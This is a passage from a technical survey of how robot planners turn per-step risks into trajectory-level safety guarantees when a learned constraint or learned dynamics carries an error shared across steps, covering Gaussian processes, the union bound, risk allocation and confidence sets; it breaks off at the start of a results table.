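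Lew and colleagues also give an example with feedback. The state x changes at the rate θx + u, and a controller sets u = kx to push x towards zero. With a fixed θ, the solution is x(t) = x(0)e^((θ + k)t), which grows without limit if θ + k is positive. They set k to −(θ̄ + 1) and give θ a standard deviation of 1, so θ + k has a mean of −1 and the controller has about a 16% chance of failing to stabilise the system. In the Brownian version with the same controller, x shrinks towards zero with probability 1, so an engineer who analysed only that version would conclude that the controller always works in the long run.

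Guarantees of stability or safety for the Brownian version therefore don't necessarily hold for the real system. Lew and colleagues leave open whether the Brownian version might sometimes overstate the risk, since its paths are much more jagged than those of the real system. They conjecture that over long horizons a standard proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller may stabilise the real system better than the Brownian version. That is plausible, because the integral part responds to accumulated error and can gradually offset a constant push, but it can't anticipate fresh noise. For guarantees, they point to confidence sets that hold jointly over time. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) presents a sampling-based planner that limits the average over the worst outcomes across the whole horizon.

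### Gaussian process predictions with and without independence

Gaussian processes are often used to learn how a system moves from one state to the next. To predict several steps ahead, a standard method computes the distribution of the next state, feeds it back into the model, and repeats. The method treats the model's errors at different steps as independent.

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, tested the effect of this assumption on four simple systems, with 20,000 simulated trajectories. One of them was

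x_{k+1} = 0.95x_k + θ + w_k,

where w_k is fresh noise with a variance of 1, and θ is an unknown offset with a standard deviation of σ_f that stays the same throughout a run. They compared it with a system that was identical except that it drew a new offset at each step. The constant offset stands for a Gaussian process with a long length scale, and the redrawn offset for one with a very short length scale. The other two systems made the same comparison for an unknown multiplier of x_k.

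For a single step, the constant and redrawn offsets give the same mean and variance, so the standard method makes identical predictions for both. Over many steps, trajectories with a constant offset spread out much more, and the standard method clearly underestimated this. Under the system's equation, a constant offset θ pushes the state towards θ/(1 − 0.95) = 20θ, so it contributes a standard deviation of 20σ_f in the long run. Redrawn offsets contribute σ_f/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2σ_f. Both contributions stay bounded because the state decays by 5% at each step, but the constant offset's contribution is more than six times as large.

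Hewing and colleagues also tested three ways to keep the correlations between steps. Drawing each trajectory step by step, as Lederer and colleagues do, gives the correct distribution, but the amount of computation grows with the cube of the horizon. Approximating the Gaussian process with a random combination of simple functions was almost as accurate with only 10 functions, though they expect realistic problems to need hundreds or thousands. The third method, which treats the dynamics as linear near the predicted path, was nearly perfect for the unknown offset but made significant errors for the unknown multiplier.

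One might expect shorter time steps to make the predictions more accurate. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, showed that under the independence assumption they make the uncertainty estimate worse. Their simplest example is a system whose state changes at the rate −ax + B, where a is known and B is an unknown constant with variance β. In the long run the state settles at B/a, so its true variance is β/a². If a solver takes steps of length h and treats the state as independent of B at each step, it arrives at

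(β/a²) × ah/(2 − ah).

With a = 1 and h = 0.1, this is about 5% of the true variance, and with h = 0.01 it is about 0.5%. The corresponding standard deviations are 23% and 7% of the true value. Shorter steps mean more redraws of B, which cancel more completely. Ridderbusch and colleagues got almost the same result when they solved each step exactly but still ignored the correlation, so the numerical approximation is not the cause.

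The calculation omits the information that the state already contains about B. If B is positive, it has pushed the state upwards since the start and will keep doing so. The state and the next push are therefore positively correlated, and this correlation accounts for most of the missing variance.

They then tested a nonlinear system, in which x changes at the rate x cos(x). They fitted a Gaussian process to nine noisy data points, drew 5,000 functions from it, and simulated each function from 150 starting values. The standard method's estimate of the spread differed substantially from the simulated spread, and again the gap widened with shorter steps. Their own solver, which tracks the correlation with past states, came close to the simulations but slightly underestimated the spread. Without the past states, its results matched those of the standard method.

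Near a point where trajectories split into two groups, Ridderbusch and colleagues' solver predicts only one group, because it approximates the distribution with a single normal curve. They also note that the underestimate may be less visible in practice, since a shorter time step often means more frequent measurements, which reduce the model's uncertainty.

Both studies used small simulated systems, but their warning has since appeared in a survey of the field. In *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) review the use of these models in a method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. They write that neglecting the correlations can "severely deteriorate" the estimate of uncertainty along a trajectory. But the most common formulation in the applications they review still assumes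 independence.

Of the roughly 30 applications in the overview, only two sample whole trajectories, both in simulations of industrial processes (a reactor and a tank system). About a third don't carry uncertainty forward from step to step. Computing time is one reason, because a controller may have only a fraction of a second to find its next action, and tracking correlations along a path takes much more computation than treating each step separately.

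### Assuming the worst at every step

An engineer could protect against a shared error by assuming the worst possible error at each step, but this may be far too pessimistic. For the robot that drives east and then back, it means assuming that the wheel pulls north on both legs, although no single misalignment could cause that.

In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attribute the excessive caution of many robust controllers to step-by-step methods, which can't account for the epistemic error staying the same over time. Their method instead draws complete functions from the Gaussian process, simulates each one over the whole horizon, and looks for a plan that satisfies the constraints under all of them.

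A finite number of draws will almost never include the true function exactly, so the method uses enough draws that at least one is likely to be within a tolerance ε of it everywhere. If a single draw is this close with probability at least p, about log(δ/2)/log(1 − p) draws are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. (The factor of 2 leaves room for the chance that the bound on p is wrong.) With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,700 draws. A smaller ε lowers p and so requires more draws. The method then adds a margin around each simulated path, calculated step by step, to cover the noise and the remaining error of up to ε. The excessive caution therefore applies only to that small error. The result depends on a known bound on how irregular the true function can be.

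Lederer and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum over 100 steps. They drew 100 trajectories, built a region that contained all of them, and checked it with 3,765 more, none of which left it. This gave at least 97.1% confidence that the true trajectory would stay inside, provided the model was well calibrated. A region based on the worst error at each step grew quickly and became much larger, even though its constants were less cautious than the theory requires.

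Overestimating uncertainty can also leave a controller without a feasible plan. In a simulated lane change in *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026), a controller that built up its uncertainty from one-step estimates overestimated it so much that, after the first few steps, no action satisfied its constraints. Using a model that directly predicted several steps ahead avoided this. One-step methods can therefore overestimate or underestimate uncertainty, depending on how they combine the steps.

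### From learned dynamics to learned costs

All of these studies concern learned dynamics, meaning a model of how the system moves. None tests a learned constraint or cost, and Scampicchio and colleagues explicitly leave both out of their survey. The size of the underestimates that Hewing, Ridderbusch and their colleagues found is therefore weak evidence of how large the underestimates would be for a learned cost.

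The rule about drawing the unknown once per trajectory does carry over, because it follows from the unknown being fixed, whatever the unknown describes. So does the formula for the variance of a sum. For a fixed path, a learned cost is in fact easier to handle than learned dynamics. An error in the dynamics moves the state, which changes where the agent next consults the model, and this feedback is what makes approximations necessary. An error in the cost leaves the path where it is. If the learner represents the cost by a Gaussian process, the total cost of a path through states x₁, …, x_T is exactly normal, with a variance equal to the sum of the posterior covariances over all pairs of states:

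Var(c(x₁) + … + c(x_T)) = Σ_s Σ_t k_post(x_s, x_t).

A method that assumes independence keeps only the T terms with s = t and drops the other T² − T.

Suppose the delivery robot takes 100 steps of 1 cm each along a straight path, far from any data, and uses the kernel from the earlier example. Its standard deviation at each step is again 0.1 and its margin is 3. With a length scale of 1 m, the chance of an overrun is about 38%, almost the same as for a fully shared error. The chance falls to 27% with a length scale of 10 cm, and to 2.9% with a length scale of 1 cm, or one step. Even 2.9% is more than 20 times the figure for independent errors.

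A shared error in a cost can also persist longer than one in the dynamics. In the example from Hewing and colleagues, the factor of 0.95 pulls the state back at each step, which limits the spread. A cumulative cost has no such pull unless the designer discounts later costs. A discount of 5% per step would cap the standard deviation at 20σ for a shared error and about 3.2σ for independent errors, as in their example. A robot can also often measure its position and correct a drift, but one that learned its costs from past feedback may get no evidence during the run that the true total is higher than its estimate.

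When a learned constraint only divides states into allowed and forbidden ones, the effect of redrawing the unknown at every step depends on the requirement. In the corridor, redrawing inflates the chance of at least one violation, so an engineer who had seen only that result might think independence is a cautious assumption. If the engineer then used it to check a budget, they would miss nearly all of the risk.

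## The union bound, from per-step risk to trajectory risk

An engineer who doesn't know how the violations at different steps of a path depend on one another needs a bound that holds for any dependence. The usual choice is the union bound, or Boole's inequality, under which the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at each step.

To derive it, sort the runs that contain a violation by the step at which the first one occurs. A run can have only one first violation, so these cases exclude one another and their probabilities add up exactly:

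P(any violation) = Σ_t P(violation at t and none before t).

Removing the condition "and none before t" can only make each term larger, which gives

P(any violation) ≤ Σ_t P(violation at t) = δ₁ + … + δ_T.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the steps are related, so the bound holds for random gusts, a wrong speed limit, and any mixture of the two. It is exact when no run can contain two violations. In the example of the 100 floor tiles, the 1% risks add up to 100%, and a violation is certain.

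The sum counts a run once for each violation it contains, so it is too large by a factor equal to the average number of violations among runs that have at least one. For the robot with the uncertain speed limit, that factor is 100. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, a 2026 paper on optimisation under chance constraints, describes the bound as loose on its benchmarks for the same reason, since the same noise affects all the constraints.

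If every step has the same risk δ, the bound over T steps is Tδ. It becomes useless once Tδ reaches 1, because no probability exceeds 1. For a per-step risk of 1%, that happens at 100 steps.

### Dividing up a risk budget

Engineers mostly use the bound in reverse, choosing an acceptable risk Δ for the whole trajectory and then setting per-step limits that add up to Δ. The simplest way is to give every step the same limit, δ = Δ/T. With Δ = 5% and 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%. In the corridor, that would limit the robot to 0.671 m/s. Because the robot's error is fully shared across steps, it could travel at 0.836 m/s and still keep the trajectory risk at 5%.

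An equal split is also wasteful when some steps are harder than others. Suppose a robot's position error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and 10 of its 100 steps run along a wall in a narrow passage. If a total risk of 5% is split equally, each step gets 0.05%, and the planned path has to stay 33 cm from the wall. If the 90 steps in the open get only 0.001% each, the 10 narrow steps can have about 0.49% each for the same total, and 26 cm is enough. The open steps then need a margin of 43 cm, but the open area has room for it.

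This is called risk allocation. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (Frey, Steiner and How, 2020) traces it to Ono and Williams, and the use of Boole's inequality across time steps to Blackmore and Ono. Earlier researchers tried to compute the trajectory-level risk directly. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, this means integrating a normal distribution with several dimensions for every time step, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

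Current planners can choose the risk allocation themselves. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026), a vehicle must stay inside one region and outside another. A constraint with risk γ requires a margin of Φ⁻¹(1 − γ) standard deviations, and the optimiser chooses the path and the values of γ together, keeping the sum of those values within the risk budget. Optimising the vehicle's feedback rule at the same time is hard because the rule changes the standard deviation while γ changes its multiplier, so the margin depends on the product of the two. Barbosa and Löfberg therefore prepare a set of feedback rules in advance and let the optimiser pick one.

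Risk allocation helps when steps differ in difficulty, but it doesn't remove the double counting. If the corridor robot drives at a constant speed, all its steps have the same risk, so moving risk between them doesn't help.

When the horizon is unknown, Δ/T is undefined. One solution is to let the allowance shrink fast enough that the total stays finite:

δ_t = 6Δ/(π²t²), which adds up to Δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

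With Δ = 5%, the first step gets 3.0% and the hundredth gets 0.0003%, less than a hundredth of its share under an equal split over 100 steps. The corridor robot could start at 0.81 m/s but would have to slow to 0.55 m/s by step 100 and 0.38 m/s by step 10,000. Slowing down does not make the run any safer, because the limit is fixed and a robot that is below it at the first and fastest step will be below it at every later step. So the true risk is 3.0% for a run of any length.

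If the risk instead comes from fresh noise, some such reduction is necessary, because a constant, independent risk at every step makes a violation certain in the long run. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes infinite-horizon chance constraints as an open challenge for methods that avoid conservative approximations. According to its review, recent constrained reinforcement learning either uses Boole's inequality or assumes that no violations can occur after a known step.

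### Replacing a chance constraint with an additive cost

The sum of the per-step probabilities is also the expected number of violations, which makes the bound useful in reinforcement learning. Wachi and colleagues present the argument in a form they take from Ono, Pavone and co-authors, who used it in 2015 to plan for robotic space exploration:

P(any violation) ≤ Σ_t P(V_t = 1) = E[V₁ + … + V_T].

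A policy that keeps the expected number of violations below Δ therefore meets the trajectory-level requirement too, but the reverse isn't true. In the corridor at 0.767 m/s, the chance of any violation is 1% but the expected number is 1. An algorithm that enforced a 1% risk by limiting the expected number to 0.01 would reject this policy for exceeding the limit by a factor of 100. The limit also has to be below 1 to guarantee anything about the trajectory-level risk.

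The additive form is popular because it makes planning easier. As Frey and colleagues explain, a joint chance constraint depends on all the states in a trajectory together, so a planner can't use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and solves a small problem at each one. Using a sum of per-step risks instead makes dynamic programming possible again. The sum also avoids the simulation error described earlier, since redrawing an unknown constraint at every step of a fixed plan doesn't change the expected number of violations.

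Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the bound to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their basic cost is 1 − Δ/T for an unsafe state and −Δ/T for a safe one. Over T steps, these costs sum to the number of violations minus Δ, so keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the trajectory risk within Δ. Their theory also covers using the trajectory-level requirement directly, but learning tended to stall when they tried it. They suggest that the signal, a single yes or no for the whole episode, may have been too sparse.

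In practice they smooth this cost and discount later steps, and the discount weakens the guarantee. With a discount factor of γ per step, the bound on the trajectory risk becomes

Δ × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1))/T.

The humanoid episodes last 500 steps. With Δ = 5%, a discount factor of 0.999 would give a bound of about 6.5%. With a discount factor of 0.99, violations late in the episode would barely count towards the cost, so the bound would be about 150%, which is meaningless.

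In simulation, the trained humanoid committed far fewer violations than one trained without a safety term using PPO, a standard algorithm. The policies also worked on the real robots without further training. But Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions of their theory don't hold in these experiments and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. Their constraints, such as a minimum height while squatting, were also given rather than learned. The inequality would also hold for a learned constraint if each step's probability included the uncertainty about the constraint.

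### Multiplying instead of adding

An alternative to adding risks is to multiply the chances of staying safe. With the same risk at every step, this gives

1 − (1 − δ)^T.

The result is correct only if the steps are independent, though it looks more reasonable than the union bound because it is always below 100%. When the steps share an unknown violation rate, it overstates the chance of a violation, as shown earlier using Jensen's inequality. For the beta-distributed rate, it gives 63%, while the actual chance is 22%.

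The product formula can also be too low. For the robot crossing the tiles, it gives 63% when a violation is certain. An engineer who doesn't know how violations at different steps depend on each other therefore can't treat it as an upper or a lower bound. When the risks are small, it is also close to the sum. With 0.05% at each of 100 steps, the product formula gives 4.9% and the union bound 5%.

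A different product is exact under any dependence. It uses the chance that each step is safe given that all earlier steps were:

P(no violation) = P(step 1 safe) × P(step 2 safe | step 1 safe) × … × P(step T safe | steps 1 to T − 1 safe).

This is the chain rule of probability. In the corridor, the first factor is 0.99. If the first step is safe, the robot's speed must be below the limit, so every later factor is 1 and the product is 0.99. With independent gusts, every factor is 0.99. For the beta-distributed rate, the factors are those of the earlier product formula, and the risk at the last step is only 0.09% if the previous 99 were safe. On the tiles, the risk rises from 1% at the first tile to 100% at the last, because each safe tile leaves fewer places for the forbidden one.

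None of this requires the robot to observe whether a step was safe. The conditions are part of a calculation an engineer can do before the run starts.

However, the conditional probabilities are often hard to compute. If a robot's position is normally distributed, removing the cases in which it has already hit something leaves a normal distribution with a piece cut off. Frey and colleagues describe a method by Patil and co-authors that replaces what remains with a new normal distribution at each step. This keeps the calculation simple, but the result is approximate and may underestimate the true risk.

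### Learning the factors in TraCeS

TraCeS, which learns a constraint from labels on whole runs, represents safety as a product of this second type. The version that Low and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 defines the factor for step t as the predicted probability that the run is free of violations up to step t, divided by the same prediction up to step t − 1. Multiplying the factors cancels everything except the prediction for the whole run. The method assumes that nothing can undo a violation, so a run that is safe up to step t was also safe up to step t − 1. The ratio is therefore a conditional probability.

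The factorisation is exact only for the network's own predictions. Its advantage is that a factor can depend on earlier steps in the run, because the network carries a summary of them forward. If a robot passes through a doubtful area twice, the network can lower the probability of safety on the first pass and assign a factor near 1 on the second. A cost that depended only on the current state would count the risk on both passes.

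This also affects the additive cost, which in TraCeS is the negative logarithm of each factor. Exact factors for the corridor would give a cost of −log 0.99, or about 0.01, at the first step and zero afterwards. The union bound gives a cost of 0.01 at every step, for a total of 1.

Averaging these costs over runs makes the method somewhat more cautious again. For numerical stability, Low and colleagues don't let the logarithm of a factor fall below −7. Suppose that 5% of a policy's runs contain one step at that floor and the network considers all the other steps safe. By the network's estimates, at least 95% of the runs are then acceptable, which is above the required 90%. But the average cost is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, more than three times the limit of 0.105, so the algorithm would reject the policy. To stay within the limit, only about 1.5% of the runs could contain such a step.

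The labels also don't determine the factors uniquely. If a run was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation began between those steps, and many sets of factors fit the labels equally well. Low and colleagues therefore treat the learned costs as useful substitutes for the true costs, not as a reconstruction of them. In their tests, the learned costs tended to peak near the step where the true cumulative cost crossed the limit, which suggests that the network usually located the violation fairly well.

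TraCeS doesn't capture a shared error in the network itself, though. It measures the uncertainty in a run's total cost by adding up the variances of the individual steps. This is correct for the noise that the model draws independently at each step, but if the network's weights are wrong, the error can affect many steps at once, and the sum leaves out this shared error. Low and colleagues say that this uncertainty score isn't meant as a full estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and they use it only to choose which runs to label next.

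### Why smaller time steps inflate the sum

A robot moves continuously, and an engineer decides how often to check its position. Suppose that a thin pillar is equally likely to stand anywhere in a hall of 100 m². A square robot, 1 m wide, drives straight for 10 m. It covers 11 m² of floor, including the square where it starts, so its chance of hitting the pillar is 11%. At any single position it covers 1 m², which gives a risk of 1%. The two simple rules then produce the following estimates:

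| Distance between checks | Positions checked | Sum of the risks | Product rule assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6 | 6% | 5.9% |
| 1 m | 11 | 11% | 10.5% |
| 10 cm | 101 | 101% | 64% |
| 1 cm | 1,001 | 1,001% | more than 99.99% |

With checks 1 m apart, the checked squares touch but don't overlap. The pillar can be in only one of them, so the sum is exact. With closer checks, the squares overlap and the sum counts the same patch of floor many times. With checks 2 m apart, the estimate is too low because the robot also drives over floor that no check covers. The union bound still holds for the six checked positions, but it doesn't account for a collision that happens between two of those positions.

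If the checks are a time h apart, the sum is roughly the expected time in violation divided by h. Halving h doubles the sum, although the robot's path and the physical risk stay the same. If the engineer instead divides a fixed risk budget Δ evenly among the steps, smaller steps make the plan more cautious. With Δ = 5%, going from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the required margin from 3.29 to 3.89 standard deviations.

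Frey and colleagues avoid this by estimating the probability that the robot passes from safe to unsafe space during each interval. A robot that stays in collision for many intervals then adds to the total only when it enters unsafe space. Their estimate converges as the intervals shrink. It requires the random disturbances to act on the robot's acceleration, not directly on its position, because otherwise the position could cross the boundary infinitely often.

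The right way to combine the risks depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023) shows this with three situations. Falling rocks in a mine can hit a robot at any moment, so treating separate moments as independent is reasonable as long as they aren't too close together. A boat in a minefield runs a new risk only in water it hasn't covered yet. When a pillar's position is fixed but unknown, that position is the only uncertain quantity, and the risk is the probability that the pillar lies anywhere in the area the robot sweeps. Smaller steps describe that area more accurately without inflating the result.

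A learned constraint that stays fixed during a run is like the pillar. For a fixed path, each step would violate some of the candidate constraints, and the trajectory risk is the total posterior probability of the candidates that at least one step would violate. In the corridor, a speed of 0.767 m/s would violate every limit that 0.7 m/s would. If the robot varied its speed, its trajectory risk would therefore depend only on its highest speed, however many steps it took.

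## Guarantees that count the constraint error once per trajectory

A robot that holds its speed exactly will break the true speed limit only if it has learned the wrong one. Most robots also face fresh noise at each step, so a gust may push them over the true limit even when the learned limit is right. The union bound is a reasonable way to add up the risk from gusts across steps, but an error in the learned constraint lasts the whole run and should be counted once.

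### Separating the constraint error from the noise

Let C be a confidence set for the true constraint θ, so that θ lies outside C with probability at most β. Suppose also that, whichever constraint in C is the true one, fresh noise causes a violation at any given step with probability at most ε. If a run contains a violation, either θ is outside C, or θ is inside C and noise caused a violation at some step. The first case has a probability of at most β, and by the union bound the second has a probability of at most Tε. So

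P(any violation) ≤ β + Tε.

With β = 0.01, ε = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.01 + 0.01, or 2%. Adding both risks at every step would instead give 1,000 × (0.01 + 0.00001) = 10.01. This total counts the risk of a wrong constraint 1,000 times, and it is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1.

The bound of 10.01 on the expected number of violations is still valid, because a robot with the wrong constraint may violate the true one at every step.

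Over 10,000 steps, the bound on the chance of any violation rises to 11%, entirely because of the noise. If the noise has a known maximum and the plan leaves room for it, ε is zero and the bound is β for a run of any length.

Suppose the robot in the corridor runs for 1,000 steps, and gusts add an error with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s to its speed. Its posterior gives a 1% chance that the limit is below 0.767 m/s, so C can be the set of limits above that. For ε = 0.00001, the robot also needs a margin of 4.26 standard deviations, or 0.085 m/s, for the gusts. It can therefore aim for 0.68 m/s, whereas splitting the same total risk of 2% equally among the steps would hold it to 0.58 m/s.

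The engineer can also choose how to divide the 2%. With β = 1.9% and ε = 0.000001, the robot can aim for 0.70 m/s, because the stricter allowance for small gusts lowers the target speed less than the larger β raises it. The shape of C also matters. A symmetric 99% interval for the limit would start at 0.742 m/s, because it uses half of its 1% to exclude very high limits, which pose no danger.

The decomposition works only if C is a set of whole constraints, so it needs a uniform bound, which holds at every state at once with probability 1 − β. Many learners instead provide a pointwise bound, which holds at each individual state with probability, say, 99%. If a path crosses 100 states with independent errors, the probability that all 100 bounds hold is only 0.99^100, or about 37%.

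For a Bayesian learner, β is the posterior probability that the true constraint lies outside C. Other methods construct C so that it would contain the true constraint for at least a fraction 1 − β of the data sets the learner might have received. The sum is the same, but the 2% is then a probability over both the data and the run, not over the run given one particular data set.

### Shadows around uncertain obstacles

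When the constraint is to avoid obstacles in uncertain positions, a confidence set becomes a region on a map. Axelrod and colleagues call this region a shadow. A region S is a β-shadow of an uncertain obstacle O if it contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − β:

P(O ⊂ S) ≥ 1 − β.

The nested regions around the refrigerator's contents in the earlier example are shadows of this kind.

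A shadow can be much larger than the set of points that are individually likely to be inside the obstacle. The thin pillar, for example, is equally likely to stand anywhere in a hall of 100 m². Its chance of standing on any particular square centimetre is one in a million, so a map of the spots with a risk of 1% or more would be blank. But a 1% shadow of the pillar has to cover 99 m² of the hall.

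The main theorem of Axelrod and colleagues concerns the region X that a robot may occupy at any time during its life. If X doesn't touch any obstacle's shadow, and the shadow of obstacle i has an error probability of β_i, then

P(the robot ever hits an obstacle) ≤ β₁ + … + β_n.

To prove the bound, let A_i be the event that obstacle i overlaps X. Since X doesn't overlap the shadow of obstacle i, A_i can happen only if part of the obstacle is outside its shadow, which has a probability of at most β_i. A collision requires at least one of the events A₁, …, A_n, so by the union bound its probability is at most the sum of the β_i.

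The proof doesn't involve time. Suppose a warehouse contains 20 fixed obstacles, each with a 0.1% shadow. A robot that stays outside the shadows has at most a 2% chance of any collision, whether it crosses the floor once or drives around for a year. It can choose its path as it goes, as long as it stays inside X. A longer trip raises the bound only if it takes the robot close enough to an obstacle to require a smaller shadow, which has a larger β_i.

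The bound grows with the number of obstacles, because each has its own unknown position, whose estimate can be wrong. With 200 obstacles and 0.1% shadows, the bound is 20%. If the errors come from one source, such as a badly calibrated camera that shifts the whole map, summing over obstacles overcounts just as summing over steps does.

To construct a shadow, Axelrod and colleagues describe an obstacle by its flat sides. A robot estimates each side by fitting a plane to noisy sensor readings, which leaves a normal distribution over the plane's parameters. For an obstacle with m sides, the method proceeds as follows:

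1. For each side, find the ellipsoid around the mean parameters that contains the true ones with probability 1 − β_i/m.
2. Mark every point that at least one plane in the ellipsoid would put on the obstacle's side.
3. Keep the points that all m sides have marked.

By the union bound over the sides, the remaining region contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − β_i, even if the sides' errors are correlated.

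Once a path is given, the method expands or shrinks each shadow until it almost touches the region the robot will sweep, which gives the smallest β_i that the path allows. Distant obstacles get huge shadows and add almost nothing to the total. This is risk allocation again, but the budget is split among obstacles instead of time steps. In a simulated example from 2017, the method used six collision checks per obstacle to certify a collision risk of 0.0022% on a path that could not be certified with equal risks for all the obstacles.

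Axelrod and colleagues also built the check into a planner that grows a tree of possible paths and keeps only the branches whose total risk is acceptable. In their test, a robot had to leave a box with a wide and a narrow exit while keeping its risk at or below 0.5%. The planner found a route through the wide exit and certified its risk as below 0.26%.

Their obstacles came from sensor data rather than demonstrations. But the theorem requires only a probability distribution over where each forbidden region lies, so it would also apply to regions that a learner inferred from an expert's detours. In the decomposition, β is the sum of the β_i, and ε is zero because X includes every place the robot might go.

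### Confidence sets that remain valid as data arrive

A robot that keeps learning during its task gets a new confidence set after every update. Each 99% set has a 1% chance of missing the truth, and over hundreds of updates the chance that at least one misses can become much larger. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) uses confidence sets that avoid this problem. The robot's constraints are known but its dynamics are not. In the main example, a free-flying space robot must carry a payload of unknown mass around obstacles. The mass doesn't change during the trip, so a wrong estimate of it is a shared error.

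They predict the next state as a known part plus θᵀφ(x, u) plus noise. The features φ come from a neural network that they train beforehand on many simulated payloads, and the robot updates only the weights θ as it moves. Their confidence sets C_t satisfy

P(θ ∈ C_t for every t ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for every t" are inside the probability, so δ covers all the updates together. With a single weight and a one-dimensional state, C_t is an interval around the current estimate with a half-width of

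(σ/√λ_t) × [√(2 log(1/δ′) + log(λ_t/λ₀)) + √(χ² × λ₀/λ_t)].

Here σ is the scale of the noise, δ′ is δ/2, λ_t measures how much information the robot has after t observations, and χ² is the 1 − δ′ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The term log(λ_t/λ₀) compensates for the repeated updates. It grows as data arrive, but slowly enough that the factor 1/√λ_t still shrinks the interval. With δ = 1%, the interval is about 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary 99% interval when λ_t reaches 100λ₀.

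The planner then works out a reachable set for each future step. This contains every state the robot could be in, for some θ in C_t and some sequence of disturbances within known limits. Along each possible path, θ stays the same. The planner accepts a plan only if all the reachable sets avoid the obstacles and respect the other limits. The safety proof conditions on the confidence sets being right:

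P(no violation) ≥ P(no violation | θ ∈ C_t for every t) × P(θ ∈ C_t for every t) ≥ 1 × (1 − δ).

The first factor is 1 because a robot whose true θ is in the set can't leave the reachable sets. There is no Tε term because the disturbances are bounded and the reachable sets already allow for the worst of them. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how long the task takes, which is useful because the duration isn't known in advance. If no route to the goal is safe for every θ in the set, the robot first makes short trips to learn about the payload, returning each time to a region where a known controller keeps it safe.

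Computing the reachable sets exactly is too hard, so Lew and colleagues approximate them. They sample up to 2,500 combinations of weights and disturbances, simulate each over the whole horizon, and take the smallest convex region around the results. Because the number of samples is finite, this region can miss part of the true reachable set, and their proof doesn't account for the missing part.

In simulations with relatively strong noise, the robot met every constraint and reached the goal in 90.0% of 250 runs when the requirement was 90%, and in 82.8% when it was only 50%. A planner that used the average weights and ignored their uncertainty succeeded in 37.2%. With weaker noise, the success rate was about 93% under either requirement. Lew and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining failures came from the approximate reachable sets, in which case a stricter δ would not have prevented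 them. The 2025 method of Prajapat and colleagues, described earlier, adds a margin to cover this kind of sampling error.

A guarantee can cover a whole trajectory and still count the shared error at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a shield to protect a learning agent. The constraint is known, and a Gaussian process models the unknown dynamics. Before the agent acts, the shield checks whether a backup controller could afterwards return the system to a known safe region within N steps without violating the constraint. If the probability is at least 1 − ε_t, the agent may act. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

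Their theorem bounds the chance of any violation by the sum of the ε_t. For a 1% risk over 1,000 steps, each check can have a risk of only 0.001%. For an unlimited run, they suggest allowances that shrink as 1/t², like those described earlier. The true dynamics are one fixed function, so a single error in the model can affect many checks, and the sum counts it each time. The shield also predicts ahead with the standard step-by-step method, which Hewing and colleagues found to underestimate the spread.

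### The joint probability under a Gaussian process

With a confidence set, the planner must guard equally against every constraint in the set, even the improbable ones. If the posterior has a convenient form, the planner can skip the set and calculate the risk of the whole trajectory directly.

Chou and colleagues do this for their Gaussian-process constraint g, which is positive at forbidden states. Take a path through K points x₁, …, x_K. The posterior for the K values of g is a K-dimensional normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the path is safe if all K values are at most zero:

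p_safe = P(g(x₁) ≤ 0, …, g(x_K) ≤ 0) = ∫ … ∫ N(z; μ, Σ) dz₁ … dz_K,

where N(z; μ, Σ) is the density of that distribution and each integral runs from −∞ to 0. The entries of Σ away from the diagonal describe how far the points share an error. If they were all zero, the integral would reduce to the product of the separate chances of staying safe.

For a path far from any data, with a 1% risk at each point and a length scale of 1 m, the integral gives a risk of about 2% over 1 m and about 11% over 10 m. Each extra length scale of new ground adds roughly one percentage point. Adding up the 1% risks at centimetre intervals would instead give about 100% for the short path and 1,000% for the long one.

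The planner grows a tree of paths from the starting point. To add a point, it picks a random target, finds the nearest point already in the tree, and steers from there towards the target to get a candidate. It then evaluates μ and Σ along the entire path from the starting point to the candidate, and accepts the candidate only if p_safe is at least 1 − δ. A planner that tested each new point separately would accept a path of any length if no single point had a risk above δ.

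Software for the multivariate normal distribution can evaluate the integral fast enough for planning, though not for split-second decisions. In the simulated car task, the planner took three minutes on average and spent about half of that on the integral. Chou and colleagues assume that the robot's dynamics are known and free of noise, so no Tε term is needed. The calculation also depends on the true constraint being a typical draw from the Gaussian process.

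In 2021 they measured the accuracy of the learned constraints on five simulated tasks: wiping a cup, driving a car over hills below a maximum height, flying a quadrotor around two boxes, flying one around a tree, and moving a three-link arm. For this measurement they classified a state as safe if μ + τσ ≤ 0, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of g at that state and τ sets the size of a safety buffer. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of states wrongly classified as safe, and the second is the percentage wrongly classified as unsafe.

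| Task | No buffer | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
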